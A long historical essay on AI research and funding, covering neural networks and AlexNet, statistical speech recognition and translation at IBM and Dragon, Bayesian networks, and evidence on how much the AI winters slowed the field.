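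Bell Labs also produced a rival method, the support vector machine. Developed by Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues, it separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Training a support vector machine has one best solution, while training a neural network can produce different weights each time and requires the designer to choose many settings by trial and error. With a few thousand examples to learn from, support vector machines often did as well as neural networks or better. In 1995 Vapnik bet a colleague a dinner that within ten years nobody in their right mind would be using neural networks like those of the day. He lost, partly because banks were still using them in 2005.

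### CIFAR and AlexNet

Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on Reagan's missile-defence programme. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a government-supported research charity, agreed to fund a programme led by him called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Its budget is usually put at a few hundred thousand dollars a year, probably less than Minsky's group received from ARPA in 1963, even without adjusting for inflation. The money mainly brought together scattered researchers, including LeCun, by then at New York University, and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

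A group of neural network researchers funded by CIFAR promoted networks with many layers under the name "deep learning". In 2007 the organisers of NIPS, a conference that neural network researchers had helped to create, rejected a workshop on the subject, so the group used CIFAR's money to hold its own nearby. CIFAR also paid students to label small photographs for a widely used set of test images.

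Alex Krizhevsky, one of Hinton's doctoral students, entered a network called AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet competition, which asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. AlexNet's guesses missed the right answer 15% of the time, and the runner-up's missed it 26% of the time. Nearly all entrants used neural networks the following year, according to IEEE Spectrum.

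AlexNet was a descendant of LeCun's ZIP-code reader and differed from it mainly in size, though it had some useful additions, such as a simpler type of unit that trained faster. It had 650,000 units and about 60 million weights, roughly 6,000 times as many weights as LeCun's network, and learned from 1.2 million pictures, about 165 times as many. Krizhevsky trained it in less than a week on two Nvidia graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each. Nvidia had designed the cards for video games, so people who bought games had paid for most of the hardware's development. Nvidia's CUDA software let researchers use such chips for other calculations.

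Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations. The 1988 Connection Machine, one of the fastest computers DARPA had paid for, would have needed 1.5 to 8 years to perform them, and a Sun workstation would have needed thousands of years. A larger grant in 1990 could have paid for more experiments and kept more students in the field, but no ordinary research budget could have paid for that much computing. Researchers also could not have collected the training images, which came from the web, because people had not yet posted millions of photographs there.

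## Probabilistic methods: speech, translation and reasoning under uncertainty

In 1997, fifteen years before AlexNet, people could buy a program that typed what they dictated at normal speed. The software came from statistical research that had continued through both periods usually called AI winters, mainly because its most patient sponsor, IBM, wanted more demand for computers and did not think of the work as AI. A smaller group of researchers used probability to fix a weakness in expert systems. By 1995, a leading AI textbook gave probability special attention.

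### Dragon and hidden Markov models

James and Janet Baker became interested in speech in 1970, when they saw its waveforms on an oscilloscope as graduate students at Rockefeller University. They moved to Carnegie Mellon and worked in DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), they relied purely on statistics, such as how often one word follows another, rather than on the knowledge of grammar and topic that most other teams used.

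Their system, Dragon, used a hidden Markov model. In an ordinary Markov model, the probability of each item in a sequence depends only on the item before it. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov tested the idea in 1913 on the letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, as Li recounts in *Read an Excerpt from "Divination Engines"*. In a hidden Markov model, nobody can observe the sequence, only signals that depend on it. For speech, the hidden states are small parts of words and the signals are measurements of the sound. The model needs the probability of each state following another and the probability of each state producing a given sound. A state can follow itself, so the model can represent a drawn-out vowel by repeating the same state.

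The program looks for the sequence of states most likely to have produced the recording. With 10 states and 100 moments in time, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible sequences. At each moment, the program keeps only the most likely sequence ending in each state, because a less likely one ending in the same state cannot be part of the most likely complete sequence. This takes about 10 × 10 × 100, or 10,000, comparisons. The search therefore avoids the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had thought would defeat speech recognition.

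Leonard Baum and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, had published the mathematics in the late 1960s. James Baker read their papers and applied them to speech. In his DARPA-funded thesis, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975), he tested Dragon on 102 spoken commands and sentences from five tasks, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words. It got 83% of the words right, but only 49% of the utterances completely right. By his formula, processing speech from the largest task took about 180 times the length of the recording, or nine minutes for three seconds of speech.

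Dragon's results were modest, and its successor at Carnegie Mellon, Harpy, did much better the following year. But DARPA's AI money had partly funded the start of statistical speech recognition. The Bakers were already at IBM when DARPA refused to extend the programme in 1976.

### Why IBM paid for speech recognition

IBM had a commercial reason to seek a problem that needed a lot of computing. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalled that the company feared computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones. A 1971 task force recommended research on continuous speech, and work began the next year. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, adds that IBM's mainframes faced growing competition from minicomputers.

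Frederick Jelinek, an engineer who specialised in information theory, came to IBM from Cornell for a summer job in 1972 and was soon running its speech recognition group. Only four of the group's early members knew anything about speech. Jelinek became famous for joking that the system improved every time he fired a linguist, although by his own account the group's three linguists simply went back to their old department. According to Haigh, IBM did not regard the work as AI. This probably helped, because the company had turned against AI around 1960. It also meant that doubts about AI in Washington did not threaten the group's budget.

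The group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel, like a bad telephone line. The program has a recording and wants the words *W* that most probably produced it. By Bayes' rule, a theorem about updating probabilities,

P(*W* | sound) = P(*W*) × P(sound | *W*) / P(sound)

The last term is the same for every candidate sentence, so the program can ignore it and choose the *W* with the largest P(*W*) × P(sound | *W*). Suppose a recording could be either of two sentences, with these invented probabilities:

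| Sentence | P(*W*) | P(sound given *W*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please send the mail | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Please send the nail | 1 in 10 million | 0.03 | 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |

The sound fits "nail" slightly better, but people ask for mail so much more often that the first sentence is about 67 times as probable. When words sound the same, the choice between them depends entirely on P(*W*), as with "two", "too" and "to" in one of IBM's examples, "Twenty two people are too many to speak to".

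A hidden Markov model supplied P(sound | *W*). To estimate P(*W*), the group counted three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a large amount of text. If "send the" occurred 1,000 times and "mail" came next in 20 of them, the probability of "mail" there would be 2%. But many valid trigrams never occur in the text, and giving them a probability of zero would make them impossible to recognise. The group therefore mixed the trigram frequency with the frequencies of word pairs and single words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a trigram that never occurred might get 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00032.

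### A hundred million words of depositions

In the 1970s it was hard to find enough machine-readable text. In *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), Peter Brown and Robert Mercer said their group first tried IBM's manuals, whose vocabulary was too large for a 1,000-word system. The group then paid typists to copy out children's books, which had the same problem. American patents on lasers were repetitive enough to yield about 1.5 million words of sentences that used only 1,000 different words.

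As its target vocabulary grew, the group collected text from more varied sources, including 20 million words of Associated Press news and 60 million from a publisher of books for blind readers. An oil company would not hand over whole documents but agreed to provide a sorted list of every 11-word sequence in them. Nearly all the sequences were unique, so the researchers could reconstruct the documents.

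The largest collection came from a lawsuit. The Justice Department sued IBM for monopoly practices in 1969 and dropped the case 13 years later. During the case, IBM employed hundreds of keypunch operators to type up the depositions, which came to about 100 million words. Research sponsors at the time probably would not have paid for that much typing.

The group had promised IBM's managers a 5,000-word system by 1984, and Jelinek said it delivered. The system transcribed sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, but it had serious restrictions:

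- Speakers had to pause between words.
- They used a microphone close to the mouth.
- Each speaker had to train the system first.

Haigh writes that a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence, while Jelinek remembered nearly real-time performance on special processors. The group presented a real-time dictation system at a conference in March 1985, so Jelinek is more likely to be right about the finished system. Haigh's slower figure may describe earlier work. The Bakers' 1,000-word program at IBM, which handled continuous speech, had taken about an hour per sentence.

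By 1986 the 5,000-word system ran on an IBM personal computer with added processors. Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues (1987), in *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer*, tested it and a 20,000-word version on seven members of their own group, each of whom had read aloud for about 20 minutes to train the system. The smaller version got 2.9% of words wrong on sentences that used only words in its vocabulary. On sentences from the larger vocabulary its error rate rose to 10.2%, partly because a word outside its vocabulary could also cause an error on the next word. The larger version got 5.4% wrong on the same sentences. These are good results for dictation, but the speakers were colleagues reading aloud with pauses, which is much easier to recognize than conversation.

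### DARPA's shared tests

DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, using an approach that Jelinek's group had already followed internally. Every team trained its system on the same recordings, tested it on recordings not used in training, and used the same automatic scoring. DARPA and the government's standards bureau ran the tests every year, and groups without DARPA contracts also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory.

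The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "Twenty two people are too many" and the program prints "Twenty people are two many", it has left out one word and got another wrong, so the error rate is two out of six, or 33%.

Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010) argues that DARPA at first wanted the tests mainly to convince sceptics that the programme would avoid the "glamour and deceit" that John Pierce complained of in his 1969 letter. Some researchers said the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the results gave managers proof of gradual progress and helped justify steady funding for decades before there was a hugely popular product. The expert-system companies had nothing comparable to show investors when their sales fell short.

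The speech recognition tasks became harder. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) reports that researchers had concentrated on questions about naval ships and air travel before DARPA planned a larger test based on the *Wall Street Journal*. Later tests used radio and television news. Error rates from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

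| Year | System or test | Speech | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Dragon, Carnegie Mellon | Continuous, 24–194 words | 17% |
| 1987 | Carnegie Mellon | Continuous, 1,000 words, any speaker | 5% |
| 1987 | IBM | With pauses, 20,000 words | 5.4% |
| 1995 | Best result in shared test | Radio broadcasts | 27% |
| 1998 | Best result in shared test | Broadcast news | 13.5% |

The last two rows, from an article in Communications of the ACM, are the most useful comparison because both tests used real broadcasts. The best error rate halved in three years, although the recordings differed. The 1995 result looks worse than Dragon's from twenty years earlier only because broadcasters use a large vocabulary and do not adapt their speech for a computer.

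The tests also favoured some methods over others. Green (2026), reviewing Xiaochang Li's history of language processing, *Divination Engines*, highlights Li's argument that statistical systems had an advantage because they were easy to test, not only because they worked best. This is a fair warning about language understanding, where a good score may measure the wrong thing, but it matters less for dictation, where users also want as few wrong words as possible.

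DARPA also helped supply the data. In 1987 Jelinek asked Jacob Schwartz, who was about to cut DARPA's funding for expert systems, to support a large shared collection of American text. By Jelinek's account, Schwartz immediately gave Wayne the job. This eventually led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which opened in 1992 and distributes text and recordings to researchers. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, explain that a lack of data that groups could share had held back research.

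### From Dragon Systems to dictation software

The Bakers left IBM in 1979 because they thought the company was too slow to turn simple systems into products. They joined a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition less than three years later. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. Dragon was about as old as the leading expert-system companies and also relied on government contracts, but its customers did not have to supply the product's knowledge themselves.

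Dragon supported itself with custom projects, simple products and, from 1986, DARPA contracts. In 1990 it introduced a 30,000-word dictation program that required pauses between words. It was popular with disabled users but not with many others. In 1997 Dragon released NaturallySpeaking, which recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, and IBM followed with a similar product within weeks. The two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. NaturallySpeaking came 22 years after Baker's thesis, and few investors would have accepted that delay without the contracts and smaller products in between.

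### Translation without knowing French

IBM's group applied the same method to translation in 1987. To translate a French sentence *F*, the program treats it as a garbled version of an English sentence *E* and looks for the *E* with the largest P(*E*) × P(*F* | *E*). The first factor is larger for good English, and the second is larger for English that matches the French. The researchers already had a way to estimate P(*E*), which they had developed in their speech work.

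For P(*F* | *E*) they needed the same text in both languages. John Cocke, an IBM computer designer, had heard from a fellow passenger on a plane that the Canadian parliament kept its proceedings on computer in English and French. Brown and Mercer said they worked on the translation idea while Jelinek was on his summer holiday and told him by telephone that everything was on schedule. (Jelinek remembered choosing the subject with Mercer on walks after lunch.)

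The program first matched sentences by their length. It then had to work out which words corresponded, although nobody had marked them. For example, if "house" is paired with *maison* and "blue house" with *maison bleue*, then "house" probably corresponds to *maison*, because both appear in each pair, and "blue" to *bleue*.

1. At first, the program assumes that each French word in a pair is equally likely to come from any English word in it.
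2. It adds up the evidence. "House" gets a full count for *maison* from the first pair, and half a count each for *maison* and *bleue* from the second. The probability that "house" becomes *maison* is therefore 1.5 out of 2, or 75%.
3. It uses the new probabilities to divide the words in the second pair again. *Maison* now goes mostly to "house", which leaves *bleue* mostly to "blue".
4. It repeats the calculation. After the second round, "house" becomes *maison* with a probability of 83%, and "blue" becomes *bleue* with a probability of 62.5%, up from 50%.

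With millions of words, the same procedure can build a rough bilingual dictionary. The researchers knew no French when they started. Several later took a two-week course, and they named their system Candide after the first novel they read in the course.

When they submitted the work to a computational linguistics conference in 1988, a reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that experts had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken. Jelinek described the paper as rejected, but the conference accepted it. The reaction shows that the approach was still unwelcome in translation, though it was already well established in speech.

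The group's funding was also less secure than its speech work had made it seem. IBM was doing badly by then, and its head of computer science called translation a luxury. DARPA rescued the project with a three-year contract and also funded translation work at Dragon and Carnegie Mellon, although American agencies had largely avoided the subject since the ALPAC report. Brown recalled that the group always proposed for the coming year the work it had just finished, so it never missed a target. Wayne insisted that the researchers publish their methods in full, which led to a 1993 paper that became the foundation of the field.

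Candide was not ready for ordinary use. In its early years, it took about ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence. Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992) reported a 15% error rate and no clear sign that IBM was developing a product. When asked how he would deal with the errors, Mercer said he did not know whether machine translation would succeed. He and Brown left for an investment company in 1993. Statistical translation became widely useful in the 2000s, after the web provided far more text.

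### Counting the same evidence twice

Expert systems needed probability for another reason, because their rules were rarely certain. MYCIN's certainty factors, which showed how strongly each rule supported its conclusion, ranged from −1 to 1. If two rules with positive factors *a* and *b* supported the same conclusion, the program combined them as

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

Two findings with factors of 0.6 each therefore gave 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.84. This is reasonable if the findings are separate evidence. But the formula also gives 0.84 if one finding is a positive laboratory test and the other is a doctor's letter that merely repeats the result. A second such letter would raise the figure to 0.936, although neither letter adds any new information about the patient. A rule writer who noticed the problem could put both findings into one rule, but the problem was easy to miss in a system with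 hundreds of rules.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a method that represents such connections directly. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link each variable to those that depend on it. Here one arrow runs from the infection to the test, and another from the test to the letter. The probability of any combination is

P(infection, test, letter) = P(infection) × P(test | infection) × P(letter | test)

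In a group of 1,000 patients, 200 have the infection. The test is positive for 90% of the infected patients and 15% of the other 800, which makes 180 correct positives and 120 false ones. A patient with a positive test therefore has a 180 in 300, or 60%, chance of being infected. If a letter repeats every positive result, the same 300 patients have letters, so the chance is still 60%.

A second, independent test needs a different diagram, with an arrow from the infection to each test. If the second test is as accurate as the first, it will be positive for 162 of the 180 infected patients and 18 of the 120 others. That makes 180 patients who test positive twice, of whom 162 are infected, so the chance of infection rises to 90%. The certainty factor of 0.84 is not a probability, so it can't be compared directly with this figure. More importantly, the network distinguishes a new test from a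 copy of an old one, which certainty factors do not.

AI researchers had avoided full probability calculations partly because the calculations seemed to require too many numbers. A complete description of 30 yes-or-no variables takes 2<sup>30</sup> − 1 probabilities, or more than a billion. If each variable depends directly on no more than three others, a Bayesian network needs at most 30 × 8, or 240 probabilities. Using the network to calculate other probabilities can still take exponentially long if it is large and has many connections.

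### Pearl's book and the first uses

Pearl published a version for simple, tree-shaped networks in 1982, and in 1985 researchers began holding yearly meetings on uncertainty in AI. The National Science Foundation supported Pearl's work. In 1988 he brought the theory together in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*.

Many early applications of Bayesian networks were expert systems with a new method of reasoning. Pathfinder, from Stanford and the University of Southern California, helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases and was supported by the National Library of Medicine. MUNIN, developed in Denmark, diagnosed nerve and muscle disorders. It was funded by ESPRIT, the European response to Japan's Fifth Generation programme, so the expert-system boom also paid for some of the work that improved on its methods. In the 1990s Microsoft used Bayesian networks to help Windows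 users diagnose printer problems.

These systems still needed experts to choose the connections and often to estimate the probabilities, so getting knowledge out of people remained a problem. But they could explain a conclusion by showing the evidence behind it. Haigh contrasts these systems with ones that learn from large amounts of data, whose internal numbers do not correspond to particular facts. Pearl has dismissed that approach as "just fitting a curve to data".

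Textbooks changed quickly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which soon became the standard textbook, emphasized probability in its 1995 first edition. Russell later said that within a few years of Pearl's work, leading researchers in both symbolic AI and neural networks had adopted probabilistic methods.

### Did the bust make room?

Haigh argues that AI became more varied in these years because researchers lost faith in the dominant approach, which made room for new ideas. Besides probability, he points to Rodney Brooks, whose robots reacted directly to their surroundings, whereas the earlier robot Shakey had used a detailed model to plan its actions. Brooks became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, and a company he founded with his students had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s. Haigh also mentions genetic algorithms,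 which combine and alter candidate solutions and keep the better ones. Two general conferences had once dominated AI, but by the early 2010s its researchers were spread across about a dozen.

These ideas predate the bust, so it did not produce them. IBM's speech group began in 1972, Baker finished Dragon in 1975, and Pearl published his first networks in 1982. Genetic algorithms date from the 1960s and 1970s, and Brooks published his approach to robots in 1986. The bust could have changed how quickly other people adopted these ideas.

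In speech recognition, hidden Markov models were spreading well before expert systems failed. Rabiner, in *First-Hand*, recalls that only Carnegie Mellon and IBM used them until the end of the 1970s. In 1980 the Institute for Defense Analyses invited selected researchers to a series of lectures, and those from Bell Labs extended the method and published papers on it in the mid-1980s. By the early 1990s most speech recognisers used it. This supports the opposing view, that statistical methods were already becoming more common and mainly needed more data and cheaper computers.

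The case for Haigh's claim is stronger in language processing, where statistical methods had to displace an established approach. Bob Moore, a specialist in formal grammars, wrote in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that when he heard Jelinek speak in 1984, he was sure the statistical approach could not be useful. He began to change his mind about five years later, after meeting Jelinek often at DARPA's technical meetings and other events. DARPA held joint workshops for speech and language researchers from 1989 to 1994, and by about 1992 statistical parsing, which works out a sentence's grammar, had become mainstream. The expert-system market had collapsed shortly before, but Moore credits his change of mind to what he learned at the meetings, not to disappointment with AI.

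DARPA's budget is the most direct evidence for the claim. Schwartz cut funding for expert systems at the same time as he increased it for speech, but speech recognition had been making measurable progress since before he arrived. The failure of expert systems probably made his decision easier, and may have brought statistical language processing forward by a few years.

Data and computers are also only part of the explanation. Li points out that IBM adopted its methods before it had enough text for them, and its search for text helped create demand for large collections. The company could start early because the project's purpose was to use computers heavily. A university group with a small grant and a shared machine would have found the same plan much harder to follow in 1972, whatever its members thought of symbolic AI.

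## How much the collapses slowed the field

The funding cuts probably delayed AI by a few years overall, and perhaps by a decade in some kinds of research. This is a judgement, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed with steady support. Counts of members, conference visitors and patents indicate roughly how far activity fell. The length of the delay depends on whether a lack of money, ideas or computers was holding research back.

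### Was there a first winter?

Haigh bases his argument that AI had no winter in the 1970s mainly on the growth of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). He reports in Communications of the ACM that SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report appeared, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew about 23% a year over that period, slightly faster than the roughly 19% a year of the previous four years. The whole ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, compared with about ten participants at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956.

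But SIGART's membership, which grew about sixfold between 1969 and 1978, measures interest in AI rather than paid research. A programmer who joined to receive the group's bulletin counted as much as a professor with a laboratory. A few years later, the bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. Computer science degrees also increased about sixfold, from 2,388 bachelor's degrees at American universities in 1970–71 to 15,121 ten years later, according to another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM. AI may therefore only have kept pace with the supply of computer scientists.

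Haigh accepts that any slowdown at DARPA hurt the leading laboratories most. Those laboratories still dominated the research. Of the nine invited papers at the 1977 conference, five were by people who had been at Dartmouth or by their former students, and a sixth was by a student of one of those students. If those few groups had lost most of their money, progress could have slowed even as membership tripled.

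The evidence that funding collapses slowed the field is thin. The National Research Council found no large fall in DARPA's support for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, although SRI's robotics group suffered. Danny Hillis, who later co-founded Thinking Machines, arrived at MIT as a freshman in 1974, supposedly the first year of the winter, and remembered its AI laboratory as growing explosively. By the time he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, he was disappointed with its results rather than its budget, because the problems looked harder and the early demonstrations had not led to anything larger.

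*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, compares several histories, including the one that contains Hillis's recollection. In some of them a winter begins around 1973, but Nils Nilsson of SRI called the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Nilsson acknowledged that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report had caused difficulties for basic research, but he thought the promise of applications had kept up total funding from government and industry. SRI had lost its own robot project, so he had no obvious reason to play down the cuts.

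Expectations had also started to fall before most of the cuts. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years. So most specialists already thought the boldest forecasts of the 1960s were wrong before Lighthill's report became public.

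On balance, Haigh is right that the field as a whole did not shrink in the 1970s. His figures cannot rule out a slowdown in basic research, which is what people who remember a first winter mostly complained about. He presents the figures as a first step and suggests that student numbers and publications would also show steady growth. Yearly budgets for the main laboratories would be better evidence of whether basic research slowed.

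### Measures of the second winter

Hardly anyone disputes the second winter, though some measures show it much more clearly than others. Mentions of AI in English-language books had fallen to less than a third of their peak by 2010 and were still declining. Conference attendance fell from 1986 until about 1999. In August 1992, Steven Vere asked on an internet newsgroup why AI had gone out of fashion in American industry, noting that there were almost no job advertisements in *AI Magazine* and almost no recruiters at recent AAAI conferences. Desimone (1992) replied that large companies were moving from fundamental to applied AI research, and that many more people now had experience in the field. Both could be right, since a growing supply of specialists makes any shortage of jobs worse. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalled that in 1993–95 researchers were still worried about a winter.

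Attendance figures depend on which meetings count as AI. As Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, neural network researchers mostly went to their own conference, NIPS, which had become much larger than the AAAI's by the 2010s. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few accepted. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019) gives 27,396 visitors for six of the seven largest conferences in 2018, after average growth of 21% a year since 2011. That growth rate implies about 7,000 visitors to the same conferences in 2011.

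The Turing Award is a poor measure of how much the winter slowed research. Haigh treats the absence of AI winners between 1995 and 2010 as part of the slump, but no AI researcher won between 1976 and 1993 either, and those years include the whole expert-system boom. Later committees also rewarded work from the lean years. Judea Pearl won in 2011 mainly for ideas he had brought together in a 1988 book, and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 prize for neural network research they had begun decades earlier.

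Patents rose while conference attendance fell. The National Research Council counted about 100 AI-related American patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, an average increase of 22% a year. A narrower count, covering only AI, expert systems and neural networks, rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996. Part of the increase came from changes in the Patent Office's rules on algorithms, so the number of inventions probably grew more slowly than the number of patents. Patents also reflect what companies hope to sell, and a company can keep patenting old ideas for years after basic research has slowed.

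Still, the patents are good evidence that companies had not abandoned the technology. IBM held the most, with 297 between 1976 and 1997, followed by Hitachi with 192. Seven of the twenty leading holders were Japanese, and they had 38% of the group's patents. The council concluded that companies were building AI into larger products instead of selling it separately. In 1993, for example, Microsoft began the Lumiere project, which used Bayesian networks to estimate when a user needed help. It became the basis of the assistant in Office 97.

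Doctorates would be a better measure of how many researchers the field was training. The council plotted American dissertations in AI and related subjects from 1956 to 1995, but the series ends too early to show the full effect of the second winter. A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who finished in 1995 had probably started around 1990, before much of the decline in DARPA's basic research budget. If a cut discouraged new students in 1993, the resulting drop in doctorates would not appear until about 1998.

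### South Korea's different timing

Most of these counts cover the United States or publications in English. In South Korea, the field grew from 1987 to 1993. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, found that the number of Korean articles with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence" generally rose between 1981 and 2000. The number of books also grew, though with some sharp drops. "Brain" and "neuro" must have matched many publications in medicine and biology, so the totals overstate the amount of AI research.

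Shin's account of the people involved is more persuasive. Several Koreans who had earned doctorates in the United States returned in 1985 and founded Korea's first AI association. Its chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, warned members in 1986 against exaggerated success stories. He blamed past failures on expecting too much from too little investment, and on using immature technology for complicated problems.

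The Korean researchers wanted computers to read handwriting in Hangul, the Korean alphabet, so that people could use them without English or a keyboard. Hangul combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into blocks, many of which look alike, and researchers increasingly used neural networks to tell them apart. Government and industry paid for the work. In 1994 Korea hosted an international neural network conference with 300 papers and speakers from 20 countries.

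Shin also describes these years as a spring in a later journal article, *The Spring of Artificial Intelligence in Its Global Winter*, but this is not independent support because it comes from the same historian. *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* notes, however, that AI there was not always flourishing. Korea also started from a small base, so its growth cannot have replaced much of what American laboratories lost. The Korean case does show that an American winter did not stop people trained in the United States from continuing their work elsewhere.

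### How a cut causes delay

The most lasting damage comes from losing people. A laboratory can buy a new computer in a few months, but it needs years to train a researcher, and a student who leaves the field in 1990 will not be supervising students of their own in 2000. Neural networks are the best-documented case. Rumelhart had to work out backpropagation in 1982 although Werbos had described it in 1974, and it reached a wide audience only in 1986. (The loss of researchers behind this delay began before either of the usual winters.)

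Computers were not the main obstacle to the first experiments with backpropagation. In 1989, LeCun's network for reading digits trained in three days on a Sun workstation. A PDP-10 of the mid-1970s was very roughly 5 to 25 times slower, depending on the model, so the same training might have taken two weeks to two and a half months of the machine's full time. No laboratory would have given up a shared computer for that long, but students could have trained smaller networks overnight. A delay of eight to twelve years in adopting backpropagation is therefore plausible.

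Funders can also delay progress by dropping an entire subject. DARPA did not fund large-scale speech recognition from 1976 to 1984, and American agencies mostly avoided machine translation for about twenty years after the ALPAC report. IBM did important work in both fields without government money, at least at first. Fukushima in Japan and Kohonen in Finland likewise continued working on neural networks. Other projects survived by changing their names. The loss of the Lisp machines probably did the least harm, because laboratories could soon replace them with cheaper workstations.

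Computers also kept improving during the winters, because banks, engineers and eventually video game players were paying for them. This limited how much a delay in research could matter. James and Janet Baker had worked on speech recognition for more than twenty years, but they set up the team that built NaturallySpeaking only after realising, late in 1993, that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous dictation. More money for speech research in 1977 might have produced better methods sooner, but customers would still have had to wait for computers that could run them.

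Delays do not simply add up. Suppose researchers had adopted backpropagation in 1976 instead of 1986. They would have trained networks to read handwritten digits earlier, then waited longer for computers powerful enough to do more. The ten-year delay in adopting the method could have left the field only one or two years behind by 2012, or not behind at all.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the role of hardware. Let *h* be the share of normal progress that comes from better computers, and let *r* be the fraction of normal research that continues after a cut. Progress each year, compared with a normal year, is then

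*h* + (1 − *h*)*r*

If half of progress comes from hardware and half from paid research, a 40% fall in paid research slows progress to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8, of its previous rate. After ten years the field has made eight years' worth of progress, a loss of two years. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real period.

| Assumption | Progress in ten years | Years lost |
|---|---|---|
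| Hardware is the only limit | 10 | 0 |
| Half from hardware, research falls 40% | 8 | 2 |
| All from research, research falls 40% | 6 | 4 |
| Half from hardware, all research stops | 5 | 5 |
| Progress needs both, all research stops | 0 | 10 |

The last two rows differ because the formula lets hardware produce progress on its own. That is reasonable for a finished chess program, which plays better on a faster computer, but the final row is more realistic for a line of research that everyone has abandoned. Even then, people who return after ten years start with much faster computers and may catch up quickly.

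Multiplying research and hardware is one way to make them depend on each other. If each contributes equally, progress is the square root of the research that remains. A 40% cut then leaves progress at √0.6 = 0.77 of normal, and the field loses 2.3 years instead of 2, so the choice between the two formulas makes little difference for a cut of this size.

How much results depend on funding matters more. If funders drop their weakest projects first, a 40% cut might remove only 20% of the useful research, and the loss in the original example falls to one year. But if so many young researchers leave that output stays 20% below normal for five years after the money returns, the field loses another six months.

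A 40% fall is close to the 45% that DARPA's information sciences budget lost after inflation between 1991 and 1996. For the field as a whole, 40% is probably too large, because not every agency, company and country cut its spending at once. The comparison also assumes that funding would otherwise have stayed level. The estimated loss would be larger if the growth of the mid-1980s could have continued, but much of that growth went to expert systems and military demonstrations, and more spending on them would not necessarily have led to better methods.

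### Could the results of 2012 have come earlier?

Leading researchers disagreed from the start about how much computing power intelligence would need. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he did not rule it out. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more cautious. He pointed out in 1963 that simulated neural networks had at most a few thousand units, while the brain was then estimated to have some ten billion nerve cells. He expected no spectacular results from such networks for a decade or two.

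Shannon was much closer to the truth. By one estimate that Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 Samsung phone was 2.9 million times as fast as the 1954 IBM 704. The phone cost about $650, while a large IBM computer of the 1950s cost about $3 million. Each dollar therefore bought about 13 billion times as much computing, an average doubling every 1.8 years for six decades.

The computing needed to train a neural network grew even faster. Training AlexNet took on the order of a million times as much arithmetic as training LeCun's digit reader had in 1989, a doubling about every 14 months. Researchers could afford this because graphics cards were unusually cheap for the computing they provided. The table shows how long some earlier computers, running at full efficiency, would have needed to train AlexNet.

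| Year | Computer | Approximate price | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Sun-4/260 workstation | $40,000 | Thousands of years |
| 1988 | Connection Machine | Millions of dollars | 1.5–8 years |
| 1997 | ASCI Red | $50 million | 5 days |
| 2012 | Two graphics cards | $1,000 | Less than a week |

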